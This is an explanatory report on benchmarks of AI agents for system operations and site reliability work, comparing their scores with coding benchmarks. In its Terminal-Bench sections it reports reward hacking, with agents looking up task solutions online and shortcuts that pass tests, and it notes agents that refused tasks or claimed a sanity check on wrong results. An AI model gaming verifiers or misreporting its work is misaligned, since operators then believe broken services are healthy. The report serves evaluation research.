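# Benchmarks of AI agents on system operations, and whether operations work will be automated after coding

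## What operations work is, and what it would mean for it to be automated after coding

Operations work means deploying, configuring, monitoring, maintaining and repairing computer systems that are in use. It includes system administration, which is looking after an organisation's machines, and site reliability engineering (SRE), which is keeping large online services available and repairing them when they fail. Since 2025, researchers have published benchmarks that test AI agents on this work. An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues commands and reads their results. The benchmarks are relevant to a forecast that agents will be able to write software before they can run it unsupervised.

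Companies long kept the two jobs apart. Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of its book on SRE, describes the usual arrangement, in which developers wrote the product and a separate team of system administrators ran it. The two teams fought over how quickly to release new versions, because developers wanted to launch features and operators wanted nothing to break while they were on call. Google tried an alternative in 2003, when it put a lifelong software engineer in charge of a production team of seven. He staffed it with people who could program, because he expected them to get bored of doing things by hand and write software to do them instead.

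### An incident, from alert to repair

Copilot cloud agent, a GitHub product that carries out programming tasks for customers, stores each task's status and results in a cloud database run by an outside provider. On 20 August 2026 the provider had an outage in one region of that database, and calls that read or wrote task status there began to fail or slow down. The programs that feed status updates into the database fell behind because they had only enough capacity to handle response times somewhat longer than normal, and the delays were much longer than that. The tasks still finished, but customers saw out-of-date information about them.

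GitHub (2026) describes in its monthly availability report how its engineers responded to a regional failure. An alert paged the people on call, who opened an incident and traced the errors to the affected region. They started a failover (a switch to a healthy region), but it did not take effect because a storage setting on the database slowed the move. They then forced the region offline and shifted the processing of updates elsewhere. This partly helped, but writes were still slow and the backlog still delayed what customers saw. Engineers added capacity, the provider's region gradually recovered, and the backlog began to drain. They closed the incident nine hours and 54 minutes after it began, once response times were normal and the backlog was gone. The follow-up work included removing the storage setting and writing an ordered list of fallback regions.

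Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a later chapter of the same book, describes the general method. The operator receives a report of a problem, judges how serious it is, examines the system, forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them. A test may just compare what the system is doing with what a hypothesis predicts, or it may change the system in a controlled way to see what happens. Once the operator has found the cause or probable cause, they make a permanent fix and write up what happened.

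In a major outage, though, Google tells its engineers to get the service working as well as they can before looking for the root cause. In one example from the chapter, a customer's application had slowed nearly tenfold, nobody could work out why, and the customer had a public launch the following week. The engineers advised moving the application to more powerful machines, which brought response times down to an acceptable level. The cause was found only some time later. An automated security scanner had triggered an old bug that created thousands of superfluous records, and the application was checking all of them on every request. The repair therefore came well before the diagnosis. Diagnosis means naming the component and cause behind a failure, and repair means changing the running system so that service returns. An agent could be good at diagnosis and poor at repair, or the reverse.

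### The tools of the job

Operators do much of this work at a terminal, a text window where they type commands and read the output. This format suits language models. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of terminal tasks, describes agents that combine many command-line tools over many steps, adjusting to the output.

Much of what an operator reads is telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies software for collecting this data, distinguishes metrics (numbers aggregated over time, such as an error rate), logs (timestamped messages) and traces (the path of a single request through the services that handle it).

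Most of the systems in these benchmarks run in containers. A container bundles an application so that it runs the same way on a laptop as in a data centre, with its own file system and share of processor and memory. Kubernetes is a widely used system that runs and restarts containerised programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes' *Overview* explains that the operator describes a desired state, such as how many copies of a program should be running and in which version, and the software keeps moving the actual state towards it. If a container fails, Kubernetes restarts it, and if a machine becomes unavailable, Kubernetes moves the work to another. Conventional software like this, which uses no language model, took over a share of operations work years ago, and the forecast concerns the work that remains.

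Infrastructure as code means defining servers, networks and their settings in text files. A team can keep these files under version control and review changes to them as it would review changes to a program. CNCF's *Infrastructure as Code (IaC)*, a glossary entry from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, contrasts this practice with setting machines up by hand.

### How a code task differs

A code task is a task whose product is a change to source code, which tests or a reviewer then judge. SWE-bench Verified was for years the best-known benchmark of this type. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that the agent receives a bug report from a popular open-source project and writes a patch, which passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking tests that succeeded before. A bad patch doesn't affect any customers, and the tester can discard it and start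 again from a fresh copy.

An operator changes a system while it is holding data and serving users. On 24 July 2026, a database job at GitHub ran into errors and was cancelled partway. GitHub (2026) says in its July report that the cancellation triggered behaviour in the database software that staff had misunderstood, and dropped a table that live requests depended on. For about 45 minutes users could not open pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project), and 113,930 attempts ran into the fault. The next day, engineers repaired a fault in the Actions service, which runs automated jobs for customers, by returning traffic to its normal routes. One of those routes led to a region where a capacity increase was still under way. About three hours later Actions broke again, and 60% of jobs failed with an infrastructure error, compared with 25% in the first outage.

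Reading the code may not help either. A ten-hour Actions outage on 6 August began with a routine deployment, so engineers rolled back the new version, but they found that the changes in it were not the cause. Replacing the running copies had briefly reduced capacity at one site, and the other sites were too close to their limits to absorb the traffic. Another July outage came from an expired security certificate. Operators also can't always reproduce a failure to confirm its cause, since that may mean more downtime for users.

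Coding differs from operations work in that the author of a code change can find out whether it works before it affects anyone. *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of Google's own use of AI in operations, draws the distinction differently. It says that a development sandbox confines a mistake, while a wrong action in production can disrupt a service widely and at once. This seems right, but it is a difference of degree. Operators can undo some changes, and GitHub ended a July fault in its login service by reverting one. Code can also do harm once it is deployed, and Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system.

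### The parts of an agent benchmark

Benchmarks of coding and operations work share a structure. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the components of a task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line problems: an instruction in plain language, an environment (here a container with the necessary files and programs), a set of tests, and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. The reference solution helps ensure that the task can be completed.

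The harness is the software that connects the model to the environment, passing the model's commands to its tools and returning the results. Examples are Claude Code, Codex and Terminus 2. Terminus 2, which came out alongside Terminal-Bench, has the model reply in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to run and a statement of whether the task is complete. A score measures the model and harness together, so the same model can score differently with different harnesses.

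The verifier is the program or judge that decides whether the agent completed the task. Anthropic recommends checking the final state of the environment, because an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. For a code task the verifier is usually a test suite. For operations work it has to establish that a service is healthy, which raises further questions, such as how long to watch the service and what else the agent may have damaged. Verifiers can also contain simpler errors. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench that found tests that expected a script at a particular file path when the instruction gave none.

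The pass rate is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, counting single attempts (pass@1) unless stated otherwise. It can make an agent look more dependable than it is. An agent that succeeds three times in four has about a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of succeeding three times in a row. A 75% pass rate may be very useful in a coding assistant whose failed patches are discarded, but it would be alarming in an agent on call at night.

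Operations benchmarks also need a broken system. They usually get one by fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a healthy system in a known way to test diagnosis and repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) injects faults at several layers of a live system and adds background noise like that found in production systems. Benchmarks differ in whether the agent may change the system. In SREGym, the agent diagnoses and repairs faults in a running system, while in the later, offline versions of ITBench, a benchmark from IBM researchers, it finds the cause of a failure from recorded evidence.

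### Three questions in one forecast

"Operations will be automated after coding" can mean at least three things, and each could be true without the others.

It can be a claim about ability, that agents become able to do operations work later than they become able to do code tasks. The lag is the time between agents reaching a given level on code tasks and reaching a comparable level on operations work. In symbols, if T_code(L) is the date at which agents first reach level L on code tasks and T_ops(L) the date at which they reach it on operations work, then

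lag(L) = T_ops(L) − T_code(L).

Suppose that in January agents first completed half of the code tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and that in September of the same year they first completed half of the operations tasks of that length. The lag at that level would be eight months. It might be longer or shorter at another level, and it would be negative if operations came first.

The word "comparable" makes the definition hard to apply. A benchmark's builders decide how difficult its tasks are, so scores of 60% on a coding benchmark and 40% on an operations benchmark do not by themselves show a lag. Matching tasks by how long a skilled person needs is better, but it is awkward for operations because some of the time can be spent waiting. The August database incident lasted almost ten hours, some of which was spent waiting for a provider to recover and a backlog to drain.

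The forecast can also be about delegation, meaning whether organisations hand operations work to agents later than they hand over coding. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade agents by autonomy. At their level 2, an agent investigates an incident and can carry out a repair, but a person must approve the plan. At level 3, it acts without approval in specific, well-defined situations. An agent with the same ability could sit at either level, depending on how much its operators trust it and what safety controls are in place. Delegation could therefore trail ability by years where mistakes are expensive, or run ahead of it if a company is careless.

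The last reading is that the number of people paid to do operations work falls later than the number paid to write software. This depends on how much operations work there is as well as on who does it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that engineering organisations are aiming to quadruple the volume of code changes with AI. If most outages come from changes, more changes should mean more incidents, and demand for operators could hold steady or grow while agents take over a rising share of each operator's work. Job counts will be hard to interpret in any case, because a count based on job titles would show a collapse if a title fell out of use, even if people still did the work. None of the people interviewed for IT Brew's *Can AI replace sysadmins?* thought that companies would necessarily still be hiring for a post called "system administrator" in a few years, but they did not expect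 the work to vanish.

### Where the boundary blurs

Operations work often can't be distinguished from coding, although all three questions assume that it can. Google hires 50–60% of its SREs through its standard process for software engineers, and caps tickets, on-call duty and manual tasks at half of their time so that they spend the rest on development. Part of the repair during the Actions outage of 6 August was new code that stopped machines from retrying jobs that were no longer valid. Infrastructure as code turns the configuration itself into program text, from which tools such as Terraform build the infrastructure. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described to IT Brew a chain in which one model spots a problem, another proposes a plan, a coding model writes a Terraform script, and a human validates the result.

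A workable rule is to separate operations work from coding by what the verifier examines. If an agent edits a Terraform file and a reviewer or a test judges the text, that is a code task. If the agent applies the file to a running system and is judged on whether the service is healthy afterwards, that is operations work, even though the keystrokes may be nearly the same. By this rule, a good deal of operations work contains a code task, and agents that improve at coding should improve at that part largely without separate work on operations. Any lag in automating operations would then have to come mainly from the rest of the job, which is finding out what is wrong with a system that has to keep running and changing it without making things worse.

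## Terminal-Bench: general work at the command line, of which operations is one part

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on command-line work. Its tasks cover system administration, programming, science, security and other subjects, and each agent receives a single score across all of them. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, which funds computing research, lead the project, and about a hundred outside contributors have written or reviewed tasks. Terminal-Bench (2025), the post that launched the first version on 19 May that year, describes the terminal as already a standard tool for both coding agents and general-purpose AI systems.

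Benchmarks before Terminal-Bench tested narrower skills. NL2Bash, from 2018, tested whether models could translate plain language into shell commands, and InterCode, from 2023, let them run commands and see the feedback, according to *TerminalWorld*. Terminal-Bench gave agents whole jobs to finish. By early 2026, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* described it as the standard benchmark for terminal agents. Operators also do much of their work in a terminal, so Terminal-Bench scores may be evidence of whether agents can do operations work, depending on what the tasks require and how many of them involve operations.

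### What a task asks for, and how the tests judge it

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the results page of an independent testing company, gives an example task in which the agent must train a text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews. The finished model must be smaller than 150 MB, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on a private set of reviews, and be saved at a specified file path. The agent can use any method within the time limit. It gets credit only if every test passes, so a model that is accurate but too large gets none.

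The tests check only the final state of the container, not the commands that produced it, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a guide by Snorkel AI, a data company that contributed tasks to the project. An agent can therefore try several bad approaches before it finds a good one and still pass.

In one task from the first release that is closer to system administration, the agent must build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from source code. The task also involves QEMU, a program that emulates a computer. Terminal-Bench's launch post describes an attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 using Terminus, a deliberately minimal harness whose only tool is a terminal window that accepts keystrokes. The model installed nano, an interactive text editor, but could not operate it properly and gave up, although it could have started again with a different tool.

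This resembles operations work because the agent installs software and builds part of a system on a machine it controls. But unlike in GitHub's database outage in August, nothing is broken at the start and no users depend on the machine, so the agent has nothing to diagnose and cannot do significant harm.

Another failure in the launch post, from a scientific task, would worry an operator more. The agent had to fit two peaks in a light spectrum, using a file whose values were not in the usual units. It looked for the peaks in the wrong places and got nonsensical numbers, such as negative heights. It said it was running a sanity check on the results but did not recognise that they were wrong. An agent that behaved like this on call might close an incident while the service was still down.

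Checking the final state works better for a kernel or a classifier than for a live service. Since version 3.0, the harness has copied the agent's output into a second container and run the tests there. According to the release post, this blocks many forms of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the verifier without doing the intended task. It also lets the project regrade old attempts when a test changes. The output may be a source patch, a database snapshot, a virtual machine image or a musical score. Tests on a database snapshot can check that the final data are correct, but not whether customers could reach the database while the agent was working on it.

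### How much of the score is operations

Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories. Snorkel AI's catalogue lists 26 of them under software engineering and nine (about 10%) under system administration. Scientific computing, security and data science have eight each.

These labels are imprecise. Two tasks that involve building existing programs, the game simulator pMARS and the image renderer POV-Ray, count as software engineering, although administrators also compile other people's software. Adding the five debugging tasks and the five on file operations would bring the operations count to 19 of 89, or about a fifth, but that is probably too high because some of those are code tasks.

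If p_admin is an agent's pass rate on the nine system administration tasks and p_other its pass rate on the remaining 80, the headline score S is

S = (9 × p_admin + 80 × p_other) / 89.

Vals AI's best recorded result on version 2.1, which kept the same number of tasks, was 87.64%, or 78 tasks out of 89. If the split between categories is also unchanged, the 11 failures could include all nine system administration tasks. This is very unlikely, but the overall score can't rule it out for any agent that passes 80 or fewer tasks (89.9%). The weighting also hides progress on these tasks. An agent that went from 50% to 90% on system administration and stayed the same elsewhere would gain only four points overall, about the width of the usual confidence interval.

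For the newer versions, even the share of operations tasks is hard to establish. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a results page from another independent tester, lists seven domains: operations, software, machine learning, science, security, hardware and media. The project's release posts for 3.0 and 4.0 don't include the number of tasks in each domain, and they give one overall pass rate per agent. If the 66 tasks in version 4.0 were spread evenly, nine or ten would be operations tasks. A separate operations score would then rise by at least ten points for each additional task passed, so it would be a rough measure even with repeated attempts.

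The companies that run the benchmark mostly treat it as a test of coding. Vals AI includes it in the coding part of its index and says it reflects the terminal tasks expected of software engineers. Snorkel AI lists it under "Agentic Coding". Because the benchmark largely tests coding, its scores are a poor measure of operations to compare with coding when judging the forecast that operations will be automated later.

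### Six versions in eighteen months

The project has revised the benchmark five times. The dates below for versions up to 4.0 come from the project's announcements and the history in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

| Version | Released | Tasks | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, more carefully checked task set |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Fixes to 28 tasks |
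| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New tasks in seven domains; best score at release about 34% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, 19 fixed, eight-hour limit for every task |
| 4.1 | By 17 November 2026 | 66 | Same tasks, updated tests |

The main reason for Terminal-Bench 3.0 was saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. The ten best entries on version 2.0 in Snorkel AI's listing score between 77.3% and 84.7%, and their margins of error overlap heavily. The new tasks spread the models out again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on 3.0.

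Version 4.0 was partly a correction of 3.0. Some agents had been running out of time or computing resources, so the team ran the tasks with far more of both than needed, then chose limits that no longer affected the results. The team also removed eight tasks. Models solved two of them every time and refused to do another two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The 4.0 release post says that frontier models now rarely or never reach the eight-hour limit, and that most remaining errors are refusals or cases where a model exceeded its output limit.

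The same models, in the same harnesses, scored very differently from one version to the next:

| Model and harness | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

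Fable 5's score fell 50 points between versions 2.1 and 3.0 because the tasks became harder. It then rose almost 11 points when the project changed the limits and removed some tasks, while Terra gained less than one point and Sonnet 5 lost two. No fixed conversion between versions would fit all three models. Plotting scores from successive versions as one line would make agents appear to get much worse at terminal work in July 2026.

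The project now numbers its versions to show which scores people can compare. The first number changes when the tasks, instructions or resources change, and everyone then has to run the agents again. The second number changes when only the tests change. The project can apply the new tests to work that agents have already done, so the step from 4.0 to 4.1 is a regrade. A change in the third number leaves old scores valid. The step from 2.0 to 2.1 came before this scheme and would now need a new first number, because it changed instructions and environments as well as tests.

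### What agents score

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on Snorkel AI's October 2026 leaderboard for version 4.0, with a score of 64.8% (±3.1 points) in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 follows with 61.8% in the same harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2% in Codex, but the full run cost about $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol.

Artificial Analysis got a different order in its own runs. In late November it ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first on version 4.0 with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. The order differs partly because some of these models are newer. But Snorkel AI also lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its score on the same version is about six points lower, at 60.9%. Artificial Analysis ranks models and doesn't name a harness for each.

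The highest 4.0 score from either company is 71, for GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which chooses among Anthropic and OpenAI models for each task. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026), published on 28 October, reports this score from tests in GitHub's command-line tool. On 17 November, GitHub (2026) announced that Fusion had joined the public leaderboard for version 4.1. Snorkel AI gives the leading 4.1 scores as 71.2% for Fusion and 65.8% each for Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 scored only one point higher than it did on 4.0, so the new tests seem to have made little difference for that model.

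Scores on version 2.1 are close to the ceiling. In Vals AI's final ranking, dated 1 October 2026, Opus 5.5 scored 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.27%, both in Terminus 2. Opus 5.5 took an average of six minutes and 23 seconds per task and cost an average of 50 cents.

The harness can matter as much as the model. In late July, Terminal-Bench's own 2.1 leaderboard gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. Vals AI found the reverse, with 57.3% in Codex and 76.4% in Terminus 2. The two sources differ by about 2 points on Terminus 2 but by 26 on Codex. Vals AI's Codex runs took less than half as long as its Terminus 2 runs, so one possible explanation is a setting that reduced the model's effort. A difference in setup alone can produce a gap of 20 points, so a gap that large between a coding benchmark and an operations benchmark would not by itself show that agents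 lag in operations.

Scores within one version show progress much better. On 4.0, in Claude Code at the same effort setting, Anthropic's Opus models rose from 23.6% (Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026) to 64.8% (Opus 5.5, released on 22 September), a gain of 41 points in under four months. The benchmark includes some operations tasks, and very likely some of the gain came from them. But the published totals don't show whether those tasks improved as fast as the rest, which we would need to know to estimate how far operations lags behind coding.

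### Faults that lower scores, and shortcuts that raise them

By May 2026 the project had found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Terminal-Bench (2026), the release post for version 2.1, sorts them into three kinds. Nine tasks relied on online resources that had since changed. Eight gave agents too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In the rest, the instructions and the tests did not match. For example, one task asked for a database query in the PostgreSQL dialect, but its tests checked for output from Spark SQL, a different system.

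Many of the reports came from users. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, had produced its own corrected version of the benchmark, which contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes. After the repairs, no task remained that every agent failed, so some of what had looked like the limit of the models' ability had been faults in the benchmark.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports scores for 14 pairs of model and harness before and after the repairs. Twelve pairs improved, and scores across all 14 rose by just under five points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved the most, from 58.0% to 70.1%. Most pairs stayed near their old rank, although the top two swapped places.

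The seven pairs that used a harness from the model's own developer, such as Codex or Claude Code, gained about seven points on average, while the seven that used Terminus 2 gained about two and a half. This reversed some comparisons. Before the repairs, Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 58.0% in Claude Code. Afterwards, it scored 63.8% in Terminus 2 and 70.1% in Claude Code. The developers' harnesses may have hit the tight resource limits more often, but neither Snorkel AI nor the project explains the pattern.

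Vals AI's figures also suggest that the repairs mattered less in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% on the old version (Vals AI, *Terminal-Bench 2.0*) and 76.4% on the new one. Opus 4.8's score rose by about two points, and Opus 4.7's did not change.

Reward hacking, by contrast, inflates scores. Terminal-Bench agents have internet access, and the tasks and their solutions are public. A Terminal-Bench statement on the 2.0 leaderboard reports several cases in which agents found solutions online. It distinguishes these from cheating by submitters, some of whom had changed the time limits or given their agents task-specific material. In response, the project requires a full record of every passing attempt and has an AI judge check these records for shortcuts. Attempts that relied on a shortcut score zero, and the project removes a submission as soon as it finds cheating.

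In later versions, the project tries to prevent the problem earlier. Before accepting a task for 3.0, reviewers ran one agent that tried to cheat on it and another that tried to solve it honestly. The project let agents use the internet because it wanted to see what they could do with all their usual tools, but told them not to look up solutions, an instruction it describes as "surprisingly effective". The public files also carry a canary string, a distinctive marker that lets developers find them and keep them out of training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the marker helps people check whether a model has trained on the tasks, but it works only if developers cooperate.

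In operations work, a shortcut that satisfies the tests is worse than a reported failure. If an agent reports that it failed, someone else can take over the problem, but if it has only made the checks pass, everyone may believe the service is healthy. Terminal-Bench gives a shortcut the same zero as a reported failure if the shortcut is detected, and counts it as a success otherwise.

### Hard tasks and ordinary ones

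*TerminalWorld* argues more broadly that the tasks in such benchmarks often differ from what developers really do, so a high score may not reliably show that an agent can handle practitioners' routine terminal work.

The history of Terminal-Bench gives this some support. For version 2.0, the project dropped easier tasks, including a "Hello World" exercise, and chose the rest to keep the best models below 50%. For version 3.0, it again looked for harder tasks. It asked experts in each field to check that those tasks were realistic, but realistic tasks can still be unusual. A set chosen for difficulty over-represents the work that agents fail at, so its pass rate does not estimate the share of an operator's week that an agent could take over.

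This could bias the result in either direction. If routine tasks are mostly easier, an agent that scores 65% on version 4.0 could do far more than 65% of ordinary terminal work. But routine work also depends on local habits, old software and half-documented settings that a clean container may leave out, and an agent could do well on difficult puzzles but have trouble with these.

Operators also need agents to be reliable on easy tasks, which a benchmark of hard tasks doesn't measure. Renewing a security certificate is easy, but an agent that forgot three in every hundred would regularly cause outages like the one GitHub had when a certificate expired. Terminal-Bench removes a task as saturated once every model in the latest generation has solved it in five attempts out of five. A model that succeeds at a task 97% of the time has about an 86% chance of solving it five times out of five (0.97⁵),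 so the benchmark can remove a task that a model still fails often enough to matter in production.

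## ITBench: finding the cause of a failure from recorded evidence

ITBench covers only the running of IT systems, whereas Terminal-Bench combines operations with many other kinds of work in one score. Researchers at IBM and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released ITBench in February 2025. In the first version, agents diagnosed and repaired live systems. In ITBench-AA, a 2026 version, they receive recorded evidence of an incident and only have to name the cause.

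### The first version, on live systems

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 scenarios. Of these, 42 concern site reliability engineering and are based on incidents in IBM's own online products. Another 50 concern security and compliance. In one, for example, the agent must write and run a check for containers that share their host's network. The last two concern cost management. In one, the thresholds for automatic scaling are wrong, so Kubernetes runs more copies of a program than necessary.

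An SRE scenario begins with a Kubernetes cluster that runs a demonstration online shop and its monitoring tools. The benchmark's software injects a fault, such as a cache that grows exponentially and uses up memory. The agent starts from an alert, such as a high error rate in one service. The researchers grade diagnosis, in which the agent has to name the cause they recorded, separately from repair, in which it has to clear the alert.

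GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best on the SRE scenarios, with pass rates of 13.8% for diagnosis and 11.4% for repair. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored about 3% on each. GPT-4o passed about a quarter of its compliance attempts and repaired neither of the cost scenarios. The abstract gives 13.8% as the share of SRE scenarios that agents "resolve", but this is the diagnosis rate. In the conference version, which has 102 scenarios, Jha and colleagues instead give 11.4%, the same as the earlier repair rate. Both figures are now only of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o.

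GPT-4o repaired the failure in 12.3% of medium-difficulty scenarios but diagnosed it in only 7.7%, so it apparently sometimes cleared an alert without correctly naming the cause. Google's engineers likewise put repair before diagnosis during a major outage. But an alert can also stop for reasons other than a sound repair.

Results also varied between runs of the same scenario. In ten attempts at each, GPT-4o correctly diagnosed scenario 8 once, scenario 13 six times and scenario 21 eight times. Jha and colleagues attribute this to small changes in the live telemetry, which alter the text the model generates. Two agents tested on a live system therefore face slightly different incidents, and a tester needs many runs to tell which is better.

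### One incident in ITBench-AA, and how it scores

The newer version replaces the live system with a snapshot, a saved record of the system during an incident. Artificial Analysis and IBM's launch post, *ITBench-AA* (27 May 2026), describes 59 SRE tasks, of which 40 are public and 19 are new and private. Each snapshot contains alerts, events, logs, metrics, traces and a map of the dependencies between services. The agent searches these files with shell commands in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis' open-source harness, for up to 100 turns. It then submits a list of the components that caused the incident. A component can be any object that Kubernetes manages, such as a group of containers or a network rule.

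In one public task, users of the demonstration shop see failures in its frontend, the part that serves web pages. The agent reads the alerts to find when the incident happened, uses traces and logs to narrow the failure to traffic through the frontend, and checks the map to see which services it affects. The configuration files contain the correct answer, a network policy (a rule about which traffic may pass) named "frontend-block-all-ports".

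Let C be the set of true causes and N the set of components that the agent names. The score for one attempt is

score = 0 if N leaves out any member of C, and |C| / |N| otherwise.

Here are four answers that an agent might submit for the frontend incident:

| Components named | True cause found? | False accusations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network policy | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Network policy, frontend | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
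| Network policy, frontend, another service | Yes | 2 | 0.33 |
| Frontend | No | 1 | 0 |

An agent that misses any cause of an incident scores zero, while naming an innocent component only lowers its score. If an incident has two causes, an agent that names both and one innocent component scores two thirds. Naming a component that is probably innocent can therefore raise the expected score. Suppose an agent is sure of one cause and thinks there is a probability p that a particular second component is also to blame. Naming only the first gives an expected score of 1 − p, and naming both gives p + (1 − p)/2, which is higher whenever p is above one third. This is a reasonable rule for an operator too, because a false lead wastes some time but a missed cause can leave the service broken.

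The headline score is an average over three attempts at each task. It equals the share of attempts in which the agent found every cause, multiplied by its average precision in those attempts (the share of named components that were true causes). A score of 47% could therefore come from an agent that found every cause in 47% of attempts and named no other components, or from one that found every cause in 94% of attempts with an average precision of 50%. An operator who checks the answers would find these agents very different to use. The launch post doesn't report the two parts separately, and the score can't be compared with the 13.8% from 2025.

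Some of the false accusations are also specific to the test. Agents lose marks if they name the software that injected the fault, such as the controller of Chaos Mesh, a tool for deliberately breaking systems. That answer is in a sense correct, because the tool did cause the failure, but such tools rarely cause production outages.

### Scores since the launch

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. No model reached 50%.

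Longer investigations were not more accurate. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns per task, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated for too long tended to add side effects and fault-injection tools to their lists. More expensive models were not reliably more accurate either. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, scored 37% at 14 cents per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cost $2.23 and Opus 4.7 cost $5.38.

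On 28 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' results page, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, Step 5 Preview second with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 52.5%. The best score had risen by about nine points in six months. Over part of that period, Anthropic's Opus models gained 41 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

This is weak evidence that agents are improving more slowly at diagnosis than at general terminal work. The Terminal-Bench figure tracks one company's models from a low starting point, while the ITBench-AA figure tracks the best model from any company. ITBench-AA also penalizes models for naming components that did not cause the failure, and Terminal-Bench has no similar penalty. A model could get better at finding causes but gain little on ITBench-AA if it also named more wrong components.

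GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-5.6 Sol, is also on the results page but not in the top three, so it scored at most 52.5%. It averaged 12.9 turns per task, the fewest of any model. It may have stopped investigating too early, but the turn count alone can't establish that.

Frontier models scored considerably higher on the versions of Terminal-Bench in use in May than on ITBench-AA, as stated in the launch post. But the best score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July, was about 34%, well below the top ITBench-AA score of 47%. The order reversed only because the Terminal-Bench tasks became harder, so a gap between these two benchmarks is poor evidence that operations work lags behind coding.

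### Correct answers without the evidence

ITBench-AA grades the list of causes, not the investigation that produced it. OpenRCA, an earlier benchmark of root-cause analysis, did the same. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that OpenRCA has 335 real failure cases with 68 GB of telemetry, and that the best model at first solved about 11% of the cases. The agent has to find one or two causes within a 30-minute window and give the component, reason and time of onset for each, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). Some errors were in the onset times, because the agent's predictions tended to fall on a boundary, presumably the edge of the window.

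An agent can get such a question right by guessing. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark of data agents, describes OpenRCA 2.0, which adds to the original OpenRCA a step-by-step record of how each cause led to the failure. OpenRCA 2.0's builders compared agents' work with this record and found that a large share of the correct answers were ungrounded, meaning that the agent had not established the evidence for them.

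Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in more detail in *Cloud-OpsBench*. They injected faults into two demonstration applications, OnlineBoutique (11 services) and TrainTicket (41 services), on a live Kubernetes cluster. After checking that each fault had produced the expected failure, they ran 12 diagnostic tools against the system and saved the responses. An agent chooses which tools to use and where to use them, and receives the saved responses. The benchmark has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault.

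For each case, the researchers also specified the facts that an investigator would need to establish, allowing for alternative routes. One case involves a Kubernetes Service, an object that sends traffic to containers with a matching label. The shipping Service was set to match "shipping_service", but the container's label was "shippingservice". The evidence is complete if the agent establishes that the Service has no working destinations and that the two names differ. One agent found that there were no working destinations, saw the name the Service was set to match, and correctly reported a mismatch, but never looked at the container's label. It had the first fact and half of the second, so its evidence coverage was (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. It got no credit on the stricter measure, evidence closure, which counts only complete investigations.

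OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right component and fault in 68% of cases on both applications, but it collected all the evidence in only 39% of cases on the smaller application and 40% on the larger. It gave a correct answer with incomplete evidence in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases respectively, nearly half of its correct answers. GPT-5 rarely collected all the evidence and then gave the wrong answer, but Alibaba's Qwen3-14B did so in about a fifth of cases.

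The researchers read 100 randomly chosen investigations that had reached the right answer with incomplete evidence, to check whether the annotations had missed any valid routes. Only five had used a valid route that the annotations lacked. In 73, the agent had stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous evidence.

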